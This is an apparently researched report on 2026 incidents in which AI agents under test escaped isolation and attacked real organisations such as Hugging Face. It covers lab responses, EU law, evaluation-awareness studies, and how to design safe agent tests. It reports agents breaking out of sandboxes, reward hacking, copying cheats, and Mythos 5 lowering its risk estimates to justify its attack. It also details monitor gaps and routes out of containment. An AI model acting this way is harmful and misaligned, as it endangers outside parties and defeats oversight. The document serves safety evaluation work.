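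Faults in earlier training tasks may also produce those tendencies. OpenAI found cases where a model in training was rewarded for getting around a broken or badly designed task, and this behaviour became more common as training went on. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its isolation and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. A badly built training task can therefore cause misalignment, as well as being an alternative explanation for bad behaviour. But Anthropic has not found a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

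Both readings also miss the influence agents have on one another if they consider only one model and one test. OpenAI lists agents' adoption of one another's goals among the causes of its incident. The agent that waited for a "GO" had judged the situation correctly on its own, but a second agent's message changed what it did.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21. It stopped using ExploitGym, locked away the research model and paused research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused runs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging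 Face. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop safely when a task is broken.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access despite these measures. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October the company ended live internet access during the training of its frontier models.

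OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the weaknesses they found included new routes to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. These findings suggest that disconnecting a test from the internet won't by itself keep its agents apart, because the agents may still share equipment or software inside the company.

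Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It has added a program that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to follow rules on isolation, instructions and monitoring. When Anthropic checked its new safeguards against the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worries Anthropic most.

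AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which it used to grant by default, and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. In July, its general security system caught the problem only after the agents had been active for days. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI intends to work with METR on a review of its own.

### Does European law cover these tests?

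The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks on Hugging Face and three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the request. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the office found them insufficient.

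Whether the EU's AI Act applies to such tests is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exemption fits OpenAI's research model well, because the company never intended to release it.

But the same article says that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing once its agents entered a real company's systems. The companies could answer that the phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and that they had planned to keep their tests inside one. The exclusion is also a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, than for a model that was never released.

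The exemption is meant to let developers experiment without the burdens that come with selling a product. That makes sense if an experiment affects only the people who run it. Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's agents attacked had no part in these tests. If anything, they were at greater risk than they would have been from released models, because the testers had switched off safeguards that released models have. It would be reasonable for the exemption not to cover experiments that affect outsiders, though the present wording may not settle whether it does.

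Timing could also complicate a case, because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, after these attacks took place. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin before the end of the month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

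## Do agents act differently when they think nothing is real?

While Claude Mythos 5 was publishing malicious code on a real software registry, it repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. If it went ahead with the attack only because it believed this, clearer evidence that the environment was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this in its September 2026 assessment by rerunning its models from points in the incident records with that evidence changed, and the results differed between models.

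### Four combinations of environment and belief

An environment is real or simulated, and an agent may take it for either. "Belief" is only shorthand here for whatever makes a model treat a system as real or as a prop. Suppose the warehouse's order agent has misread the hospital's form and is about to order 400 boxes:

| | Agent thinks the system is real | Agent thinks it is simulated |
|---|---|---|
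| **Real ordering system** | It has a reason to check such a large order. | It may send the order to see what happens, and a supplier ships 400 boxes. |
| **Simulated ordering system** | The test shows roughly how it would behave at work. | It may check the order only because it suspects a test, or send it because no supplier exists. |

An agent that thinks nothing is real may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. In a test, a dangerous agent may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching. On a real system, an agent may do harm it would otherwise avoid because it mistakes real targets for simulated ones.

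A little algebra shows when a test will mislead. Let *b* be the share of runs in which the agent thinks its environment is simulated. Let *hₛ* be how often it does harm when it thinks so, and *hᵣ* how often it does harm when it thinks the environment is real. Its overall rate of harm is *b hₛ* + (1 − *b*) *hᵣ*. If *hₛ* and *hᵣ* are the same in tests and in real use, the rate in tests minus the rate in real use is

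(b_test − b_real) × (hₛ − hᵣ).

A test misleads only if the agent can to some extent tell tests from real use and acts on the difference. Suppose an agent recognises 80 percent of simulations and mistakes 10 percent of real systems for simulations. If it does harm in 2 percent of runs when it thinks nothing is real and in 20 percent otherwise, its overall rate of harm will be 5.6 percent in tests but 18.2 percent in real use. Swapping the 2 and the 20 gives 16.4 percent in tests and 3.8 percent in real use. This second agent is safer in real use than the test suggests, but just over half of the harm it does there comes from mistaking real systems for simulations.

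### How well do models recognise a test?

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was an early study that measured it. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), nine models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

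Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues ran a similar test with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. But the models were partly judging style. They rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than real conversations with other models, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in the ratings.

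Asking a model whether it is in a test also puts the idea into its prompt. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of agents told to cover up crimes, added such a question to its scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 always answered that it was in a test, but in some transcripts models took the question itself as a sign of a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore regard their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

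Relying on models to mention a test can underestimate their awareness, because they may recognise one without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models wrote with a simple measurement of their internal activity. At the best point in each model, the measurement separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the measurement hardly predicted what a model wrote in response to any particular prompt. The real prompts were ordinary chats and the test prompts came from a public benchmark, so the measurement may also have picked up differences in style.

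Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Lynch and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) compared runs in which the model said its situation was real with runs in which it said the situation was a test. *I must delete the evidence* cites that paper, along with work by Needham and colleagues, as showing that models often behave well only when they think they are being evaluated. This is an error, because Lynch and colleagues' comparison can't establish a cause. The models' own statements determined which group each run fell into, and runs in which a model wrote "this is a test" may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully the model reasoned.

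Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers weakened internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) used a similar method on open models and found significant effects that differed between models.

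Editing a model's written reasoning has had less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another, by Knecht and colleagues, in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Both results can hold, because a model may still recognise a test after the sentence "this is a test" is deleted from its reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites further work suggesting that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to doubt a test result, but it doesn't show whether the model would behave better or worse outside the test.

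A model may also guess wrongly what a test is for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) recreated parts of the Hugging Face incident with public models. In one impossible task, the open model GLM 5.2 raised concerns about making up data in 47 of 64 runs, but about hacking in only 2. Agents that suspected a test most often guessed that it measured whether they would invent data. In another task, some agents got hold of the test's scoring code and worked out that asking other agents for help would raise their score. Asking for help was the misbehaviour the researchers were trying to measure, so they had to exclude those runs.

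### Replaying the incidents with different evidence

To find out what signs of reality did to its own models, Anthropic used a method called resampling:

1. Choose a point in the record of an incident, such as the moment before a harmful decision.
2. Change something the model has seen by then. For example, add a security certificate that only a real website would have.
3. Run the model from that point many times.
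4. Compare its behaviour with runs from the unedited record.

Because the rest of the record stays the same, a difference between the two sets of runs probably comes from the edit. These were the main results:

| Model | Change to the record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Actions against outside systems stayed near 45 percent |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Uploads by the planned route fell to 0 percent |
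| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Stopping within 10 actions fell from 5.5 to 0 percent |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Stopping rose to 100 percent |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Contact with its systems barely changed, from 69 to 67 percent |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | Contact fell to 23 percent, nearly all of it only reading |
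| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | Contact fell to 0 percent |

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 percent of runs without the added signs of reality and 88 percent with them. It went ahead about as often in both cases. Even after the flat statement, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 percent of runs.

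The research model responded more to reality, though not reliably. In reruns of up to 10 actions from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped again only 5.5 percent of the time. If every further 10 actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would be more likely than not to stop within 130 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth. The 100 percent result also needs cautious interpretation, because Anthropic had put the conclusion into the model's own reasoning, where even a neutral sentence raised stopping to 14 percent.

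Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that a company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, so mistaking reality for a simulation doesn't explain its attacks. More proof that the company was real made no difference, but evidence about permission stopped the attacks. An agent therefore needs to know which systems it may touch as well as which ones are real.

An agent's own earlier actions can also outweigh an instruction. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

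Resampling can exaggerate such effects, because a model that starts from a record full of attacks may simply continue the pattern. For longer reruns, another Claude model made up the results of each command, so those runs were partly simulated too.

### A simulated replication

Anthropic also built new scenarios to avoid starting from a record of earlier misbehaviour. In these, a cybersecurity exercise had no permitted solution, and another AI system played the surrounding internet and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious code, in 82 percent of 150 runs. The figures for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31 and 33 percent, too close to show that either is safer than the other.

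In every harmful run, the model had written that some part of its environment was fake. Mythos 5 usually called the whole environment simulated, but in 24 percent of its harmful runs it took the computers to be real and the people to be bots or actors. The newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do serious harm.

But the models were right that the environment was simulated. An agent that attacks a target it has correctly identified as simulated may harm nobody, and Anthropic says that concluding nothing is real is less worrying if clues in the scenario justified it. The replication gives some information about *hₛ*, how often a model does harm when it thinks nothing is real, but it can't show b_real, how often the model would mistake a real system for a simulation. The 82 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often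 Mythos 5 would attack real companies, and the lower figures don't show how safe the newer models would be on a real network.

Training may make a model more likely to mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards thinking they are in one when they are unsure. Suppose 99 of every 100 environments an agent has encountered were simulated, and it now sees evidence that is 10 times as likely in a real one. The odds that this environment is real are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. An agent could therefore reason correctly from its past experience and still conclude that a real environment is probably a simulation.

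Even if an agent thinks an ordering system is probably simulated, it isn't reasonable to go ahead with a doubtful order. If there is a 10 percent chance that the system is real, a mistaken order for 360 extra boxes means 36 unwanted boxes on average, while asking the operator takes little time. An agent that treats every exercise as real may refuse tasks that testers legitimately need it to attempt. Testers can prevent much of this by listing the systems the agent may attack, so that permission doesn't depend on the agent's guess about what is real.

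### What a model says it believes

In July, Anthropic took Mythos 5's statements about a simulation as evidence of what the model believed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated as fact that the model had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". Anthropic later withdrew the inference, and its experiments give several reasons to doubt it.

**The model could read the evidence correctly.** Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each command from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described new evidence as real only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions.

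**The model's answers varied with when and how it was asked.** Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers, but by action 250 it did so in only about 15 percent. Describing the question as a private note raised the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm from 13 to 27 percent. The wording of the questions also affected the answers.

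**Mythos 5 changed its estimate to suit its plan.** In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent when the questioner asked why it was continuing. Across the cases where it admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission after the same challenge 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 percent of the time.

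The best reading of this evidence may be that the model held a poorly supported belief that was convenient for finishing the task. The evidence doesn't prove that the model secretly knew the truth, and Anthropic found no sign in its written reasoning that it was knowingly dishonest. Tools for reading its internal activity gave a signal of "this is real" at 19 percent of the actions where it wrote about a simulation, but Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false explanations. The flat statement that the host was real also stopped the planned upload, which would be odd if the model had been certain of that all along.

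Agents' silence about being in a simulation is just as hard to interpret. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) used a simulated space habitat and replaced clocks that started at zero and obvious placeholder names, because agents had taken them as signs of a simulation. Afterwards, only three reports from 672 runs contained "simulation" or a related word, and none said the agent was in one. The paper notes that this result covers only what agents wrote in their reports, so it can't guarantee that they believed the habitat was real.

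### When one agent tells the others

In a group, agents can read each other's doubts about whether their environment is real. Suppose one dispatcher writes, "This warehouse is a simulation, so we can skip the aisle check." A second dispatcher may treat the message as evidence, although the first has no better evidence than the second. If the second agrees, the first may take that as confirmation.

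Many groups will contain at least one agent that has such doubts. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, had groups of five agents assign work in a simulated company's chat. Two of the five represented employees who privately refused to work with the same colleague, and had to justify their choices without revealing this. Across 70 groups running on open models, 90 of the 350 agents, or 26 percent, treated the situation, the people or the data as invented. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90. With the other five models, 7.6 percent of agents had such suspicions. At that rate, if suspicions arose independently, about a third of five-agent groups would still include at least one suspicious agent:

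1 − 0.924⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Suspecting a test made no large difference to agents' honesty in this setting. Among the agents for the two employees with a secret, 83 percent of those that suspected a test gave false or misleading reasons, compared with 74 percent of those that showed no sign of suspecting one. Most of that gap came from differences between models. Taraz and colleagues measured each agent's suspicion separately and did not measure whether it passed from one agent to another.

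In their reproduction, Slocum and colleagues found that GLM 5.3 occasionally posted warnings to other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated. They suggest that such messages could build up a shared memory and make later agents more suspicious. But a script produced the other agents' notes, so there were no real agents for the warnings to influence.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often one agent's claim that "this is a simulation" changes what others in its group do. The closest evidence comes from a monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that Anthropic uses to review its models' work. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 record when the model's reasoning was included, and about 50 percent when it was left out. So one model's claims about a simulation can persuade another, at least when the second is judging actions rather than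 taking them. It is not known whether an agent would also carry out an attack because of such a claim, but the agents that copied cheats or joined the attack on Hugging Face show that messages and examples can change what agents do.

Researchers could test this directly by putting the same agents in the same simulated workplace and varying one message from a colleague. The colleague would tell some groups that the environment was simulated, others that it was real, and the rest something irrelevant. By recording each agent's view before it read the message, researchers could distinguish agents that the message persuaded from those that already suspected a simulation.

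A second agent could also correct the first. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence without the history recognised most of it as real, so a second agent that hadn't spent hours on the attack might do the same. In the warehouse, the second dispatcher should therefore see the supplier's replies before it reads the first dispatcher's explanation of them.

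## How should an evaluator choose an environment?

An evaluator should first write down the claim the test has to support, then choose the least dangerous environment in which that claim could prove false. The claim should name the agents, the failure and an acceptable rate, as in "The three warehouse agents order a wrong quantity in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries." A claim like "The warehouse agents are safe" is too vague. The specific claim also rules out environments where agents can only talk, because they never place an order there.

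Zheng and colleagues derive such claims from the job an agent will do. They start with broad principles, such as protecting the customer's interests, and turn each into a failure an observer could recognise in that job. A delivery agent, for example, might order food that the customer is allergic to. This approach finds problems that more general tests miss. Models that looked safe on AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, could still fail often when attackers interfered with ordinary deliveries and bookings.

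The claim should also cover the pressures the agents will face. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks attacked outside systems in simulations but still looked largely normal on broad safety tests. If the warehouse agents will sometimes get impossible deadlines at work, the test should include some.

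### Matching claims to settings

| What the claim is about | Suitable setting | A test for the warehouse | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in reasoning | Conversation only | Show the agents the order form and past orders, and compare their answers before and after discussion | Whether they would look up the past orders themselves |
| Group dynamics | Simulated world | Run many copies of a floor that two dispatchers share | How real robots and customers would respond |
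| Misuse of tools | Isolated copy of the real system | Let the agents place orders in copied software, and send them a fraudulent email | How suppliers would react, and what a persistent stranger would try |
| Bodily harm | Staged physical trials | Drive slow robots around a dummy, then faster ones | Rare combinations of faults |

A setting that is more realistic than the claim requires isn't always better. A live system, for example, is a poor place to find out why agents misread a number, because its runs are hard to repeat. For claims about groups, the evaluator should also test one agent alone for comparison.

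### From simulation to live use

Some claims, such as the one about wrong orders, eventually need evidence from several settings. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence for these settings. Its test is a controlled simulation with 1,072 scenarios, in which one model plays a user who pressures an agent for up to four turns. In one scenario, the user urges the agent to close a building permit even though the records show a fire inspection is still pending. On average, the 12 agents tested behaved unsafely in 47.1 percent of episodes.

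Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulation can't fully reproduce ambiguous surroundings, unreliable tools or the conflict between finishing a job and staying safe. They suggest three further stages as future work, but don't specify what agents must show before moving on. For the warehouse, these conditions would be reasonable:

1. **Controlled simulation.** Every tool works as designed, so the evaluator can trace a failure to its cause. Before the next stage, the agents should keep wrong orders below the chosen rate across enough separate runs, and the monitoring should catch mistakes that the evaluator has planted.
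2. **Simulation with uncertainty and tool faults.** Stock counts are out of date and some orders fail without an error message. The agents should ask for help when information is missing, and shouldn't report a failed order as complete. Before the next stage, someone should also try to contact a supplier from inside the copied system and fail.
3. **A copy of the real application.** The agents use the real ordering software with no supplier attached. Before live use, matching runs in the simulator and the copy should give the same results, and staff should have practised stopping the agents and cancelling an order.
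4. **Limited and monitored live use.** A person approves every action that could have serious consequences, which is the one safeguard that Jia and colleagues do specify. The warehouse should relax this only if harm stays within the forecast rate and the approvers reliably reject bad orders that the evaluator slips in.

A new model, tool or permission should send the agents back at least to the copy, because the earlier results describe a different system.

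Nubank, a digital bank, already uses a version of this approach for customer service. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), its agents in simulation use tools with the same formats as the live ones, but tools that would change an account return made-up responses. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty setup before customers encountered them, but the bank still decides whether to release an agent based on live results.

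When agents control machines, even a perfect score in simulation can mislead. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, repeated simulated smart-home tests on real lights and watched the lights with a camera. They define the false clearance risk as the chance that a test fails on the real equipment, given that it passed in simulation:

FCR = P(fails in reality | passes in simulation).

The simulator passed all 240 light trials, but the camera recorded 42 failures, so the false clearance risk was 17.5 percent under those conditions. These failures lasted less than a second. In five pilot trials, an agent switched a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator passed all five, but the camera showed the light still on each time. The light went off soon afterwards, so a later check would have found nothing wrong. This delay is harmless for a lamp, but a worker could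 lose a finger to a robot arm that is still moving when the software reports that it has stopped.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a second simulator, which agreed with the first in every case that both covered. Agreement between simulators can therefore be as weak a check as agreement between copies of one model. Real measurements were more useful, since a risk estimate based on earlier trials with the camera predicted failures better than a simple baseline in all 11 later sessions.

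The camera could be wrong too, so Zhan and colleagues used it only after confirming that it could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. Dusk and midday sun spoiled some sessions. Their method gives one of three verdicts: clear the agent if the evidence supports the simulated pass, abstain if the evidence is missing or unreliable, and escalate if passes turn out to be failures. The option to abstain is useful in any test, because evaluators can easily count a missing measurement as a success.

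### Forecasting from replayed conversations

An evaluator can also start from records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 series:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
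2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the results, though they improved the method after the model's release. The other comparisons were retrospective.

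Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92 percent of cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 54 percent. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because problems that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each problem's rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They helped more when a rate did change. For example, misstatements about tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and the forecast was 198.

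The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the likely main cause.

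Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than standard tests do. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at most 2.6 times as often as real ones.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results, and tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex. They gave this simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services.

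A judge then saw a real ending and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. This is a strong result, but the judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4 and may have shared blind spots. The accuracy figures above come from chats, so they don't measure how well the method predicts agents' behaviour.

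Outside evaluators usually can't access a company's records. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. There may be no comparable public collection for groups of agents.

### What replaying a group would require

Williams and colleagues replayed one reply at a time, and early experiments with longer replays of chats brought no meaningful improvement. For a group of agents, replaying a single reply would miss most of what matters. If the warehouse replaced one dispatcher's model and replayed only its next message, it might see the new dispatcher copy a colleague's shortcut, but it would not see the order agent copy the dispatcher afterwards.

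The evaluator would need to save the state of the whole group at one moment, including every agent's prompt and notes, the shared files, and any undelivered messages. All the agents would then have to continue from there, because their old replies would no longer fit what the new agent said. They would also need to share one simulated set of tools, so that if one dispatcher sends a robot into aisle 4, the other's next sensor reading shows it there.

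If each simulated tool result were correct 99 percent of the time and errors were independent, a run with 200 results would be free of errors only about 13 percent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). When agents belong to different owners, as on Moltbook, there may be no single company that holds all the records needed to start a replay.

### How much evidence does a group provide?

Suppose an evaluator runs ten simulated warehouses with 25 agents in each. The agents in one warehouse read the same messages and copy one another, so they don't provide 250 separate pieces of evidence. For *k* worlds of *m* agents, where ρ is the correlation between agents in the same world, the number of independent agents they are worth is

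n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

This is the earlier formula for correlated voters, multiplied by the number of worlds. If ρ is 0.3, the result is 250 / 8.2, or about 30. If 20 percent of the agents cheat, an evaluator who treats them as independent will report a margin of error of about 5 percentage points instead of about 14.

Adding agents to each world hardly helps. With 100 agents in each of the ten worlds, the total is equivalent to 33 independent agents. Twenty worlds of 25 agents are equivalent to 61, with half as many agents in total. The evaluator also needs several worlds per condition to estimate ρ, and *Emergence World* ran each condition only once. If the claim is about whole worlds, such as whether a town survives, ten worlds give a sample size of ten.

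The same caution applies to physical tests. Zhan and colleagues point out that repeated trials in one home aren't trials in independent homes. Similarly, an evaluator who runs 1,000 deliveries on one warehouse floor learns a lot about that floor but little about other buildings.

A test with no incidents also proves less than it seems to. If the true rate is *p* and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no incident in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is the solution of

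(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/*n*. For 122 runs, it is about 2.5 percent. At that rate, a warehouse with 10,000 deliveries a year could have 250 incidents after passing the test. If none of the 250 agents in the ten simulated warehouses did any harm, the limit would be about 1.2 percent if they were independent, but about 9 percent if they were worth only 30.

AISI's challenge had 122 runs, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of them. If these had been independent runs of one model, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. But AISI used seven models, and some later agents reused what earlier ones had left online, so that range is too narrow.

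Many serious failures are much rarer. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, ran the simulations in which agents from several developers attacked a real website. Its report, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, an evaluator with 122 runs would miss the problem almost 99 percent of the time, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

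An evaluator can estimate the rate of rare failures by sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for failures that occur once in 10 million conversations. A million ordinary replays would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing such a failure. But suppose all these failures arise in a recognisable 1 percent of conversations. A million replays from that 1 percent would contain about ten failures, and the evaluator would multiply the measured rate by 0.01 to get the overall rate. This method misses dangerous situations that nobody thought to include, so rare and severe harms also call for barriers that work however the agents behave.

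### Realism against containment

Evaluators disagree about how much internet access a test should allow. Irregular argues that hacking tests sometimes need controlled access, because real attackers use the internet and scenarios without it "lose fidelity". According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to use hardened environments without internet access. AISI allows access when testers can justify it.

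Closing everything off can leave an environment almost empty. AISI notes that this can suggest to an agent that it is in a test, and the agent might then deliberately underperform. But a richer environment can also change what the test measures.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied tests in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and writes the results of another model's tool calls. They showed each tested model a transcript from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The models picked the test 1 to 14 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. The researchers then had the auditor draft several versions of each step, revise them using the tested model's criticism, and keep the most realistic. This raised the range to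 6 to 26 percent.

The more realistic tests matched their original instructions less closely. In the original scenarios, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found proof of wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. The realistic versions never created that situation, so GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work that it had refused when the original tests stated them openly. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will contact a regulator should therefore check that the more realistic test still gives the agent a reason to do so.

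An environment can often be both realistic and contained, because realism depends mostly on what agents observe and containment on what their actions can affect. For a hacking test, the evaluator can download the necessary tools beforehand and supply saved copies of public websites. Saved copies can't provide other people's unrehearsed reactions. If the evaluator's claim depends on those reactions, the evaluator should recruit people who agree to take part, as in *Agents of Chaos*.

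### Rules for running the test

The summer's incidents suggest several rules that apply to most tests of agents with tools.

**Instructions should state what is allowed and what isn't.** AISI's instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't but, according to OpenAI (2026), didn't explain how agents could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. An evaluator's instructions should therefore cover accounts, passwords, messages to people and anything else an agent might find, and tell the agent to stop and report if it is unsure.

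The network should block whatever the instructions forbid, because instructions alone aren't enough. Irregular gave its agents the internal addresses of their target, but a few still attacked the real website that shared the target's name. Irregular also recommends checking fictional names again before every run, because someone may have registered a matching web address since the last run.

**An evaluator should check that agents can solve the task in the way its designers meant.** AISI is adding such checks. The evaluator can run a known solution through the finished environment just before the test begins. Difficult tasks can still pass this check, because a person can write a solution to a task that no model has solved. If the evaluator wants to see how agents react to an impossible task, the environment should be fully closed. Whether or not the task can be solved, agents need a permitted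 way to give up.

**Every connection needs a justification, including those between runs.** An evaluator who wants internet access should name the sites the agents need and explain why saved copies aren't enough. Shared internal services need the same scrutiny, since OpenAI's agents used one as a message board. If the claim is about single agents, each run should have its own copy of every service, and the evaluator should erase those copies afterwards, which also keeps the runs statistically independent. If the claim is about a group, the agents should have a channel that the evaluator records.

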